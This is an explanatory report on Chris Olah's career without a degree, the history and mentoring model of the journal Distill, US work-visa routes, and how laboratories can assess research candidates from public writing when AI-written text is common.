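He also reported an experiment that mostly went badly. He took networks that recognized handwritten digits with an error rate of 1% and replaced their final step with a method that labels each image based on the most similar known images. This cut the error by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. When he trained networks for that method from the start, the error rose to 4% or 5%. He admitted that he had put little effort into tuning these networks. Elsewhere in the post, he also admitted that he knew very little about the knot theory he was using.

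The post gave a laboratory good evidence that Olah could find a well-defined question, prove a small result and say what he didn't know. It gave less evidence of whether he could finish a long project or do useful work on large networks, since his examples were deliberately tiny.

### Two years as an intern

By this time Olah was visiting research groups and giving talks about results he calls "very modestly interesting". After he spoke at Google, Jeff Dean, a senior engineer there who had helped found Google Brain, offered him an internship.

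The internship had started by October 2014. *Visualizing MNIST*, his post from that month on drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, thanks Google's deep learning group for having him as an intern and names Dean as his host. The April post suggests that he had not started by then. His two-year fellowship would have ended around mid-2014, so he seems to have moved from the fellowship to the internship with little or no gap in support.

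Olah's internship at Google Brain "went on and on and on", in his words, for two years. The team had about 30 people, and he was the youngest, since even the other interns were doctoral students. Several colleagues had children his age. He did some work on generative models, which produce images or text, and made what he calls a very minor contribution to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Mostly he tried to work out what was going on inside neural networks, though much of what he tried didn't work very well.

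He learned part of his speciality at Google. *Visualizing Representations*, a post from January 2015, offers a theory of how to visualize high-dimensional data based, he jokes, on "my whole three months" of working on it. Google had hired someone promising and given him time to become an expert. He says Nielsen had earlier persuaded him to take interactive visualization seriously.

The group also gave him readers. In *Visualizing MNIST*, he thanks Ilya Sutskever, Ian Goodfellow and several other Google researchers for their comments. A doctoral student would be lucky to get that much expert criticism. When his colleague Alexander Mordvintsev presented the first DeepDream results, Olah dropped all his other projects to join the work. He found that the method could show what a network associated with a single category. The images it produced for "barbell", for instance, included the arms holding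 it.

His managers could watch all this for two years before they made him a permanent employee. By then, including his time under Nielsen, he had done two and a half to three years of supervised research, a good part of a doctorate. People seem to have assumed that he had finished one. Doctoral students would call him "Dr. Olah" and ask to be his interns, which disappointed him because he had been hoping to make friends.

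### What got Olah the job

Google made two decisions about Olah, probably based on different evidence. The first was to give him an internship, which is a small risk for a company because it can let the internship end. Olah connects Dean's offer to the talk, where Dean could presumably hear him explain his research and answer questions. Dean may have read the blog, and it may have helped, but Olah does not give it as the reason.

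The second decision was to keep him, and the long trial must have counted most. By 2016 Google had seen firsthand how Olah chose problems and what he did when experiments failed, so it didn't have to infer these things from a blog post. He spent much of the internship on blog posts, so Google could still consider his writing, but it could also see the work that never reached the blog.

*Understanding LSTM Networks* (Olah, 2015), one of Olah's most widely read explanations, uses a series of diagrams to explain a type of network that can carry information across long stretches of text. He had practised the explanation in two seminar series that he taught, and he thanks his colleagues at Google for their feedback. It appeared on August 27, 2015, when he had been an intern there for most of a year, so it cannot have won him the internship, though it may have made Google keener to keep him.

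The role of personal connections is harder to judge. Nielsen trained Olah, and Bengio and Amodei commented on his April 2014 post, so some researchers already knew him by the time of the internship. But he says he got his visits by emailing laboratories, and he does not credit anyone with introducing him to Dean. His connections clearly made him a better researcher, though there is much less evidence that they got him into Google.

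An employer who wants to repeat this should therefore copy the trial before anything else. Google later ran a more organized version, the Google Brain Residency. Its first class had about two dozen people with varying backgrounds in machine learning, who spent a year in the laboratory. Such a scheme puts some of the burden on the candidate. Two years is a long time to be an intern, and someone with a family or debts might have had to take a permanent job elsewhere.

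### His advice to other people

People often email Olah to ask whether they should go to university, and he thinks almost all of them should. Working alone takes self-discipline and the willingness to keep going without deadlines, and he often sees people who lack them. Some of the Thiel Fellows he saw thrive had finished an undergraduate degree before they turned 20, and many others had completed a large personal project in software or science.

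He considers such a project "a pretty good test" of who might do well outside university, provided they can afford to support themselves. When Wiblin asked if this path was only for the very talented, Olah guessed that self-motivation mattered most, though he added that he could not say much about people very different from himself. He also regrets part of what he missed, because university makes it much easier for a young person to find friends and romantic partners. He did not understand at the time how much he was giving up.

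He is more neutral on doctorates. He tells people to compare the specific university or company groups they could join and ask where they would learn most. A university once encouraged him to apply for a professorship, and he concluded that many institutions in machine learning care more about results than degrees. He also pointed out that other researchers at these laboratories lacked the usual credentials, naming Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models and has no doctorate.

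Olah's case shows that a major laboratory could hire someone without a degree and get excellent research from them, but not how often this would work. Nobody has counted the people who left university, wrote careful emails to laboratories and heard nothing back, and they are seldom interviewed. Olah says the field was also easier to enter then, because it was much smaller and growing fast. In a group of 30, one senior person could offer a place to a speaker he liked. Olah's advice that most people should get a degree is more informative about the chances of success than his own career, because it draws on the many people who have written to him and on the other fellows he knew.

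### Getting a US work visa without a degree

Immigration rules can require a foreign candidate to have a degree even when the laboratory does not. Olah is Canadian, and he spent his fellowship in Canada because he had no visa to live in the United States. In the 2021 interview, he said that almost all US visas require an undergraduate degree. He described his own visa, for an "alien of extraordinary ability", as the main option for someone without a degree.

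The temporary work visa of that description is the O-1A, which covers science, education, business and athletics. Federal regulations set no degree requirement for it. Instead, an employer or agent has to show US Citizenship and Immigration Services that the person is "one of the small percentage who have arisen to the very top" of their field. A major international prize, such as a Nobel, can be enough. Anyone else needs evidence of at least three of these:

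- nationally or internationally recognized prizes for excellence in the field
- membership of associations that demand outstanding achievements
- articles about the person's work in professional publications or major media
- experience of judging other people's work
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- a critical role at an organization with a distinguished reputation
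- high pay

Even if the petition meets three criteria, the officer then weighs the evidence as a whole and can still deny the petition. It normally also needs a written opinion from experts in the field. The first approval lasts up to three years, and extensions are usually for one year at a time.

Several of these suit a person with a strong public record. Olah's petition is not public, but he had published articles and original research, and DeepDream had drawn a great deal of press attention to his group's work. Public work can therefore help such a candidate with both the employer and the immigration officer. Someone with one excellent article and no reputation might well convince a laboratory but still fail to qualify.

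The filing fee for an O-1A petition has been $1,055 since April 2024, or $530 for small employers and non-profits. Most employers also pay $600 towards the asylum system, but small employers pay $300 and non-profits pay nothing. A faster decision has cost another $2,965 since March 2026. At these rates, a large laboratory that wanted a faster decision would pay $4,620 plus legal fees, and it should check the agency's current fee schedule before filing.

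Olah's claim about degrees overstates the law. The H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, is for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific subject, but the worker can qualify through equivalent experience. Under the usual formula, three years of specialized training or work count as one missing year of university. The worker must have worked alongside people with degrees or the equivalent, and must show evidence that others in the field recognize their expertise.

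The formula does not help young researchers much. Someone with no university education would need twelve years of suitable experience to replace a four-year degree. Olah had about one year of university, so he would have needed around nine years of experience, but he was about 21 when he started at Google. The formula is more useful to a programmer in their thirties who wants to move into research.

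Most companies also face an annual cap on H-1B visas and usually have to enter a lottery. In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with many new petitions for workers outside the country. That order was due to expire after a year unless extended, so an employer considering an H-1B would need to check whether it still applies.

Two other routes may suit some candidates. The TN, for Canadians and Mexicans, requires a degree for most of its listed professions, but a computer systems analyst can qualify with a post-secondary diploma and three years' experience. The L-1 has no degree requirement and lets a company transfer a manager, or an employee with specialized knowledge of its work, who has spent at least one of the past three years working at one of its offices abroad. A laboratory with an office in Toronto or London could hire a candidate there first and see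 how the research went before applying for an L-1.

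## How Distill found and trained contributors

Chris Olah got into Google through a talk and a long internship, a route few people could have found by looking for it. When he stopped writing about machine learning on his blog in March 2017, he wanted to give other people who were good at explaining research a better route. Most of his articles had taken between 50 and 200 hours, and people had read them more than two million times. He still worried that the work was not quite legitimate, and others who did it told him they felt the same. He and Shan Carter founded the journal Distill to treat good explanations as academic publications, hoping that more people would then write them.

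### Research debt

Two days after the launch, *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) set out the theory behind the journal. Programmers take on technical debt when they use shortcuts that save time now but make the software harder to change later. Olah and Carter thought researchers did something similar when they published results without explaining them well. Poor explanations and half-digested ideas pile up, and every newcomer has to struggle through them.

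Some arithmetic shows why this gets worse as a field grows. Suppose each of N researchers spends a hours explaining their own work and b hours understanding each colleague's. Each person then spends this many hours in total:

a + b(N − 1)

In an invented example, each researcher spends 10 hours explaining their own work and 5 hours understanding each colleague's, which comes to 30 hours per person in a group of five. If everyone spends 40 hours explaining their work more carefully, and understanding each colleague's then takes only 2 hours, the total rises to 48 hours per person. In a field of 100 people, the same change cuts the total from 505 hours to 238. Olah and Carter argued that when it takes too much effort to understand everyone else, researchers retreat into narrower specialities.

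Writing a better explanation takes effort from the researcher and mostly benefits other people. In Olah and Carter's experience, most good researchers simply had nothing to gain by taking time away from new results. They thought this was a bigger problem than any wish some researchers may have to make their work look difficult. People who wanted to specialize in explanation lacked a career path and places to learn, and colleagues did not see their work as a real contribution. A journal could help with recognition. Distill had peer reviewers, and its articles appeared in Google Scholar like any others. It also listed all the authors at the top, whereas a personal blog tends to give most of the credit to its owner.

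In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter also wrote that refining an idea can take as much understanding as discovering it, so a field cannot hand the job to less skilled people. If they are right, an employer can treat a good explanation as evidence of research ability as well as writing skill. In a review of the journal's first year, Distill (2018) gave Gabriel Goh's article on momentum as an example. While turning a mental picture into an interactive diagram, Goh found gaps in it. In particular, momentum changed the problem's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how sharply the error curves in different directions) in a way Goh had not expected. This is only one example, chosen by the editors who had published it.

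### From submission to publication

A Distill article was a web page, so authors prepared it much as programmers prepare software. Distill asked them to put the article in a repository on GitHub, a site for storing code and discussing changes, and then email the editors. An editor took about one to four weeks to decide whether the article was a plausible fit. Peer review took another one to three months, depending heavily on how quickly the authors responded. The editors warned that an outstanding article often took its authors more than 100 hours, and that Distill would have to reject some good articles.

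Distill's reviewers filled in a worksheet, scoring each submission from one to five on 11 questions. In the final version of the worksheet, one question concerns the significance of the contribution, which could be a better explanation rather than a new result. Five concern communication, including structure, prose and diagrams. The other five concern scientific honesty, such as how well the evidence supports the claims and how easily someone else could replicate the results.

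The reviewers wrote their comments on GitHub. When the editors published an article, they also made its repository public, so anyone could read the reviews and earlier drafts. Readers could still raise problems after publication, and some sent in corrections. An employer who looks up a Distill article can therefore see what the reviewers objected to and what the author did about it, which most finished papers don't show. If an article was rejected, its author could decide whether to show anyone the reviews.

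Distill's editors could not handle their own articles, so an acting editor from outside the team took over, as Phillip Isola did for the activation atlas. The editors had been relying on the journal's steering committee for acting editors. By August 2018 this happened so often that they changed how they found acting editors, so as not to keep bothering the committee.

### Editors as teachers

In the journal's first years, editors helped authors improve their submissions because most researchers lacked the design skills for this kind of article. The editors, who were volunteers with full-time research jobs, helped design diagrams and improve the prose. Distill estimated that this work took 20 to 80 hours per article. Looking back in 2021, Distill's editors described feedback and mentorship as the journal's largest function.

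Olah's theory of why explanations fail suggests what an expert could learn from this help. Authors have already memorized the terms and know why the subject is worth the effort, so their own text seems clear to them and they have trouble finding its faults alone. Readers have to hold all the new terms in mind and may not yet see why they should bother. When they complain that a passage is hard to follow, the author often adds more detail, which makes it worse. Olah recommends diagrams, annotated equations, reminders in the margin and fewer technical terms.

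The teaching often came too late, because authors had settled an article's foundations before submitting it, and these were hard to change. The editors would have preferred to advise people early in a project and to choose people whose interests were close to their own, but they were trying to mentor whoever submitted an article.

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers, with an average of 23 citations each. At 20 to 80 hours per paper, mentoring would have taken between 240 and 960 hours. The total was probably higher, because editors also helped with an undisclosed number of submissions that they later rejected. That month the editors dropped their mentorship policy and, at least officially, began considering only complete articles and judging them as they stood. Three years later they wrote that each article still took significant work.

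Distill also found editors among its authors. Arvind Satyanarayan, a specialist in data visualization and in how people use computers, co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and joined the editorial team in August 2018. The editors later invited other authors to join. Someone who wanted to edit articles in a discipline Distill did not normally cover could submit their own article in that discipline, and the team would review it. The editors thus used public work to choose colleagues, as an employer might. The post was unpaid, though it gave authors responsibility and contacts.

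### The Distill Prize

The founders also set up a prize for clear explanations and kept it legally separate from the journal. Distill expected each winner to get $10,000 from an endowment of $125,000. Olah contributed $25,000, and the other donors included DeepMind, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and Jeff Dean, who had offered Olah his internship at Google.

Another donor, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave $25,000 to the prize, partly to build relationships with researchers who can think and write clearly about how machine learning systems work (*Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*). It expected such researchers to also be more open to thinking about the risks of advanced AI.

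The prize's first round received 59 submissions, about five times the number of papers Distill had published by then. Some were lecture series lasting many hours, and the editors had no good way to judge them. They had planned to decide by the end of February 2018, but by August they had still not awarded the prize, partly, they admitted, because they were being perfectionists. They set a new target of Thanksgiving. The prize's page lists no winners.

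More people were explaining machine learning than were writing for Distill, but the prize was a poor way to find the others because nobody had decided beforehand how much time to spend on each entry. An employer who invites applicants to send whatever work they are proud of could easily have the same problem.

### The Circuits thread as a second way in

A full Distill article required mature research and a great deal of work on its presentation. The Circuits thread required less, because each of its short articles could cover a single family of neurons and the editors expected early, exploratory results. The editors also invited experts in neighbouring fields to comment.

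The authors organized the thread in an open Slack channel, where anyone could suggest an article. People who had already written for the thread decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor would settle any disagreement. Newcomers who did not know where to start could ask for a small project. The editors hoped this would encourage more people to take part, but they considered the format an experiment that might turn out to be terrible.

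The thread had an advantage over the journal for training researchers because people could get advice before they had finished the work and watch more experienced researchers discuss open problems. A small project also let both sides try working together. If it went badly, the newcomer had lost a few weeks at most, and nobody had to reject an article that had taken 100 hours.

*Curve Circuits* reported 600-odd members, but its wording doesn't make clear whether they were in the channel or in Distill's whole Slack workspace. Only two of the thread's nine authors, Egan and Lim, came from outside OpenAI. If the channel had 600 members, about one in 300 became an outside author.

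This was not the success rate of people who tried, because anyone could join the open chat group in a minute, and many members of such groups only want to read. A fairer comparison would use the number who asked for a project, which is not public. People could also contribute without becoming authors. *Curve Circuits* has six authors and thanks ten people for detailed feedback on the draft.

### From contributor to paid researcher

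Only two Distill authors are documented as having got research jobs through their articles. One is Goh, but OpenAI may have been as interested in Goh's doctorate as in the momentum article.

The other is Andreas Madsen, who was working at NearForm, a software company, when Distill published Madsen's single-author article *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* (2019). The article shows how much each earlier character affects the next prediction of networks that read text one character at a time. When one network tries to complete the word "grammar", for example, it first relies on text from much further back, then on the most recent letters as more of them appear.

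Madsen was still working without a research post more than a year after the Distill article, when TWIML AI's *Neural Arithmetic Units & Experiences as an Independent ML Researcher* (2020) introduced Madsen as an independent researcher in Denmark. By then Madsen had a paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and talked about the difficulty of working with limited resources and the importance of finding collaborators. Madsen then took a doctorate in a branch of machine learning at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. In February 2025, nearly six years after the Distill article, Madsen (2025) announced a job at Guide Labs, a company building language models that people can interpret. Guide Labs was therefore hiring someone who already had a doctorate in the field.

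No one is documented as having moved from the Slack channel to a paid research post, though someone may have done so without announcing it. The editors' list of what they thought Distill had achieved included mentoring, the free article template, the work of the people involved, and encouragement for authors, but they did not claim that Distill had got anyone a job.

### Why the editors stopped

By July 2021 the editors no longer believed the theory that had led them to start a journal. Institutions with flexible standards took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and more conservative ones did not take it seriously even after Distill had reviewed it. Olah thought that only a small group in between cared whether an article had appeared in Distill. Someone applying to a laboratory such as OpenAI may therefore have gained little from Distill's name, but could have gained a lot from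 forty hours of an editor's help with the article.

The editors also now thought that so few people wrote such articles mainly because the work took so much effort and required an unusual combination of scientific and design skills. They had earlier mistakenly blamed the lack of a suitable journal. Olah pointed out that nobody will write a tutorial for the sake of a career if it takes five times as much work as an ordinary paper, even if a university treats the two as equal. The people who did write tutorials strongly wanted to, regardless of the career benefit.

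Distill's output fits this explanation. The journal numbered its publications, reaching 13 in August 2018 and 31 in July 2021. That is about six a year, counting each thread once and including editorials, which is roughly the same rate as in the journal's first two years. A venue, a prize and over a million readers had not led to more articles each year. However, tired editors with little time for reviewing could also have limited the number.

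Distill's editors were also trying to do two incompatible jobs, helping authors with their articles and deciding whether to publish them. An editor might support an author for weeks and then have to reject the article, which was hard on both of them. Sometimes the editor had contributed so much that the author offered to share the byline. This would have been a fair reward, but the editor could not then have judged the article independently.

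Critics complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors. The editors answered that few people had long experience making interactive articles, and that some of those people naturally ran the journal. They thought their own articles were good for readers, and they had an arm's-length procedure for accepting them. Even so, they avoided publishing several that they considered valuable, because of the appearance of favouritism.

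Several volunteers burned out. Spending fifty hours improving someone else's article was comparable to writing a short one, and the editors had never set clear limits on what they owed authors. As they became exhausted, reviews slowed until Distill was much like the ordinary journals they had hoped to improve on. They considered handing Distill over to others but wanted to preserve its odd character.

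Distill's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, lists its years of operation as 2016 to 2021. In July 2026 the journal was still on "indefinite hiatus" and closed to submissions. Its template is still free, and the editors advised most authors to publish articles on their own websites. The idea of research debt is still in use. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) argued that researchers were still producing knowledge faster than anyone was explaining it.

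### The cost of mentoring 50 authors a year

A laboratory or charity could pay people to do what Distill's editors did in their spare time. The table below uses the editors' range of 20 to 80 hours and assumes one author per article. It also assumes that a full-time mentor costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, and spends 900 of 1,800 working hours with authors.

| Mentoring per author | Total for 50 authors | Full-time mentors | Cost per year |
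|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 1,000 hours | 1.1 | $220,000 |
| 50 hours | 2,500 hours | 2.8 | $560,000 |
| 80 hours | 4,000 hours | 4.4 | $890,000 |

The authors' own time would cost more. At 100 hours each, they would spend 5,000 hours on their articles, plus the time for the underlying research. A programme that wanted people without savings or an understanding employer would have to pay them too.

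It is hard to estimate how many of the 50 would become researchers. 80,000 Hours credits Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, with mentoring about 50 people over four years, roughly seven of whom now do important work at leading AI companies. If a Distill-style programme did equally well, it would take about 140 to 570 hours of mentoring for each person who reached such a job. It might do much worse, since Distill's editors mostly helped people present research rather than learn to do it.

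Paying mentors would solve some of Distill's problems. They would not have to mentor in the evenings after a full-time job, and they could accept a fixed number of people and start before the research was finished. A programme could also forbid mentors to judge work by people they had mentored, which would leave them free to become co-authors.

The Alignment Journal, a new journal about making advanced AI follow human values, has some of these arrangements. Philanthropic funds support it, and in 2026 it announced that separate staff would run its operations while a board of eight senior editors made the scholarly decisions. A member of its advisory board can hear complaints against editors. However, the journal would not suit another Circuits thread well, because it plans to reject interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model without a formal claim about what such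 findings can establish.

A larger budget would not immediately produce more people who can teach both science and design. A programme with money for four mentors might find only one who was good enough at both. At 80 hours per author, that mentor could take on 11 authors a year.

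## How to judge a research candidate by public writing

A laboratory that cannot afford mentors still has to decide how much weight to give an unknown candidate's article. The article is free to read and may reveal a lot about its author, but little about what happened while they worked on it.

### What an article shows

Vague prose can hide confusion, but an interactive diagram has to show the right picture at every setting of its controls. An author who misunderstands the subject will probably get some of the pictures wrong, so a good diagram is strong evidence of understanding.

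An employer can also run the candidate's code. Changing one input and checking whether the result still holds may take an hour, and it helps distinguish a real effect from a lucky example. Finishing an article like those Distill published, without a boss or a deadline, also shows persistence.

How well someone chooses problems is harder to judge. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah compares research to a market. A researcher can work on something that everyone agrees is important, which gets it done slightly sooner, or look for something that most people undervalue. An employer can therefore check what others had already written on the subject and ask the candidate why it needed another article. Three or four articles are much better evidence than one, because a single article records only one choice, which a friend may have suggested.

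### What it hides

An article with three authors may be mostly the work of one. A single author may also have had a lot of help, since some early Distill articles each took more than 50 hours of editors' time. Self-published articles may have had help too because, as Distill pointed out, many authors ask colleagues for comments before publishing. A language model can now write the text, program the diagrams and suggest experiments.

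Readers do not see the projects that the author abandoned or how long the finished one took, so three months of work can look the same as three years of work.

A good explanation also doesn't show whether its author can produce new results. Olah and Carter argued that explaining an idea well may take as much understanding as discovering it, but the person explaining it knows from the start that there is something to explain. A researcher may spend weeks on a question that turns out to have no interesting answer, and has to decide when to give up.

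### From article to job in five steps

These steps run from cheap to expensive, so an employer can stop early with most candidates.

1. Read the work. Someone who knows the field should run the code and write down any doubts before looking at the author's education or employer. An employer should be careful about letting an AI model rank the articles: *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, warns of a feedback loop in which evaluators prefer text that a model wrote.

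2. Establish the candidate's share. The contribution notes and the code's history of changes are good places to start. Ask the candidate what the article would have lacked without them, then ask a co-author or editor the same thing. Ask what they used AI for and how they checked its work.

3. Question them on it. Put the same core questions to every candidate and have each interviewer score the answers before they compare notes. At least one question should change something in the article. The author of an article on momentum, for example, could explain what happens on a simple bowl-shaped error when β is 1. Nothing then damps the movement, so the weights keep swinging past the best value without settling.

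4. Set a paid trial task lasting two to five days. An interpretability team could give the candidate a small network and three neurons and ask what each one detects. One of them should have no tidy answer, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, to see whether the candidate admits it. Candidates can use AI tools if the job allows them, but someone should watch them work for an hour or two and ask why they chose each experiment.

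5. Work alongside them for a few months on a fixed contract, with a date for the decision and a written description of what would count as success. Google learned most about Olah in this way, during a two-year internship.

Every extra step in hiring drives some applicants away. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which requiring a recorded interview scored by AI cut the number who continued by about 53%. Women and the best-qualified applicants were especially likely to drop out. An employer should therefore talk to candidates in person and save the trial for people it seriously expects to hire.

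### What predicts job performance

Psychologists have tested many selection methods by comparing people's scores with how well they later do the job, or are already doing it. They report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if the score is useless and 1 if it predicts performance perfectly. If interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with performance, someone who scores one standard deviation above average in the interview will do the job 0.42 standard deviations better than average, on average. (A standard deviation measures how spread out a group's scores are.)

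For years the usual estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance came from Schmidt and Hunter (1998), who summarized 85 years of research. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many such estimates were too high, mostly by 0.10 to 0.20.

The mistake was in a statistical correction. When an employer hires by a test, the people it hires differ less in their scores than the applicants did, which makes the test look weaker than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. If the employer hires the top half, the standard deviation of the scores falls from 1 to 0.60, and the adjustment is about

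1 / 0.60 = 1.67

However, about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, according to a follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Their employers had almost always hired them by some other method. Unless that method was closely related to the test, the standard deviation stays at about 0.90 or more, and the adjustment should usually be less than 10%. Earlier researchers had often applied the large adjustment to all the studies.

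The table compares the two sets of estimates. About nine in ten workplaces should do better than the figure in the last column.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Low estimate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
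| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | No estimate | No estimate |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score them on the same scale. This predicts performance about twice as well as a free conversation, so the scoring in the third step is worth the trouble. Some structured interviews still predict much better than others. Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of the correlation between structured interview scores and job performance as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24.

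A work sample is a piece of the job that the employer sets and scores. The trial task is a work sample, but a published article is not, because its author chose the task, took as long as they liked and worked unobserved. The 0.33 therefore doesn't apply to a portfolio. Work samples also don't suit people the employer plans to train. If a laboratory plans to hire a graphic designer and teach them machine learning, the trial should test only what they need on the first day.

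Years of education predict job performance very little (0.10), which seems to support hiring without doctorates. But that figure averages many kinds of job and measures time spent in education, whereas a doctorate in machine learning is training for a particular kind of work. Academic performance is a somewhat better predictor. *Making the grade?* (2024) found a correlation of 0.21 between academic performance and job performance across 114 samples.

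Psychologists still disagree about the new estimates. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, called the new ranking "flawed and misleading". They argued that some methods may look better than others only because the studies of them needed different amounts of correction. Sackett's team has replied to them, and had answered an earlier, similar critique by saying that large corrections in studies of existing employees would require unusual conditions, such as an employer hiring at most one applicant in ten by a method very similar to the test. An employer does not need to settle this dispute, because even the lower 2022 figures for structured interviews and work samples are well above the 0.10 that Schmidt and Hunter gave for years of education.

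All the figures may also understate how well these methods work. They mostly measure how well the methods predict performance ratings, and *Selection tests work better than we think they do* argues that actual performance accounts for only a small part of the differences in such ratings. This problem could be worse in research, where a manager may need years to find out whether someone's idea was good.

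Employers can also combine methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged the results for every combination of up to five common methods, including structured interviews and ability tests. The average was 0.47 with the new figures and 0.51 with the old ones.

### How AI-written text changes hiring

The best evidence on AI and written applications comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the job, and gave a zero if the worker had pasted in an old application.

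Before ChatGPT appeared, a score one standard deviation higher for tailoring an application to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who wrote better-tailored applications were more likely to complete the job. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish.

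Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signal. The most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These numbers come from a model, so they are less certain than the change in employers' behaviour.

Employers responded by looking at workers' records. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around April 2023, when the site gave some workers a tool that wrote applications for them. The link between tailored applications and callbacks weakened by 51.8%, while the link between workers' reputation scores and callbacks grew 22% stronger. Workers who had written the least tailored applications gained most from the tool. Cui and colleagues warn that relying more on reputation may favour established workers over newcomers, though they found no change in overall hiring or in how many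 jobs workers completed.

A laboratory that stops trusting articles and goes back to degrees could also make worse hiring decisions. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Degrees may likewise be harder to fake than articles but less informative.

Before ChatGPT, the average application on Freelancer.com was 89 words long and took about a minute and a half, including the time to read the job description. Nobody has done a comparable study of research articles. An article that took a hundred hours required far more effort, so its value as a signal could fall further, but it also gives an interviewer much more to ask about.

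Recruiters cannot reliably spot AI-written text by reading it. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students in the Netherlands write cover letters for jobs at four large companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. Access to ChatGPT improved the letters by about 0.2 standard deviations and helped weaker applicants most. It did not make recruiters more likely to want an interview, partly because it did not improve the sections on the applicant's motivation. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters had involved AI. The students used GPT-3.5 in 2024, and today's models write far better, so an employer should not count on a personal passage to reveal AI use.

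In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues on hiring and start-up investment, applicants' use of ChatGPT also reduced screening accuracy by 4% to 9%. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which summarizes the experiments, suggests that assessments without AI may restore some of what employers have lost.

Economic theory gives some support to the paid trial. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can produce both written work, with AI help, and evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised trial. Vaccari assumes that strong applicants have a bigger advantage in the trial. If so, the most efficient way for them to stand out is to use the trial first and add written work only if the trial is too short to separate them from weaker applicants. In the model, AI can also make things worse even when employers still identify the right people, because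 strong applicants have to produce more and more to distinguish themselves.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, find less support for hiring by public work. When applicants differ enough in their ability to manipulate what they submit, the best policy is to nearly ignore submissions and choose by qualifications and work history. They still find some value in hiring people with strong records directly and letting some of the others compete on submitted work. A laboratory that puts little weight on credentials could hire this way, and Vaccari's result suggests that the competition should include a supervised trial.

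### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people apply to a laboratory and 20 of them are suitable. Eight of the suitable people have published a strong article, and so have 20 of the 980 others. If the laboratory considers only people with strong articles, 8 of 28 are suitable, or 29%, compared with 2% of all applicants.

AI help then lets 98 unsuitable people each produce a strong article. The laboratory now has 106 articles to consider, and 8% of their authors are suitable. The suitable people write as well as before, but a strong article is now much weaker evidence that its author is suitable.

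A paid trial that passes 80% of suitable people and 10% of the others would raise the share to 76% without AI help and 40% with it:

(8 × 0.8) / (8 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.1) = 76%

(8 × 0.8) / (8 × 0.8 + 98 × 0.1) = 40%

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People with a strong article | 28 | 106 |
| Suitable share before the trial | 29% | 8% |
| Suitable people who pass, on average | 6.4 | 6.4 |
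| Unsuitable people who pass, on average | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| Suitable share after the trial | 76% | 40% |
| Cost of trials at $2,000 each | $56,000 | $212,000 |

With AI help, the laboratory pays almost four times as much to find the same 6.4 suitable people, and more than half of those who pass are unsuitable. Structured questions before the trial would cut the cost. If 40% is still too low, the laboratory needs the fifth step, a few months of working together, before it hires anyone permanently.

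The calculation assumes that the trial screens out unsuitable people whom the article did not. If candidates can use the AI model that wrote their article to complete the trial too, far more than 10% of the unsuitable candidates with articles will pass.

Twelve suitable people are missing from the table because they had no strong article, so the laboratory never considers them, however good its trial is. AI could help some of them write one. If all 12 did so, 20 of 118 authors would be suitable (17%), and the trial would find 16 suitable people on average instead of 6.4.

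### Who can afford to write an article

People can publish research even if universities rejected them or they never applied. Publishing online requires no tuition, and a self-taught programmer in a country without a strong machine-learning department can do it, as a Stanford student can. A hundred hours spent on public work is also a tiny fraction of the time a degree takes.

But the hundred hours an article takes are unpaid, whereas many doctoral students receive a stipend. At five hours a week, that is 20 weeks of evenings and weekends, which may be easy for someone living with their parents and nearly impossible for someone with two jobs or a small child. Learning enough to have something worth writing takes much longer. Olah lived on his Thiel Fellowship while he was learning.

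An author who knows researchers can ask them to comment on a draft, as Olah did with Yoshua Bengio in 2014. The finished article may then make that author seem more of a natural researcher than one who had nobody to ask. Some skilled people also cannot publish their best work because their employer owns it.

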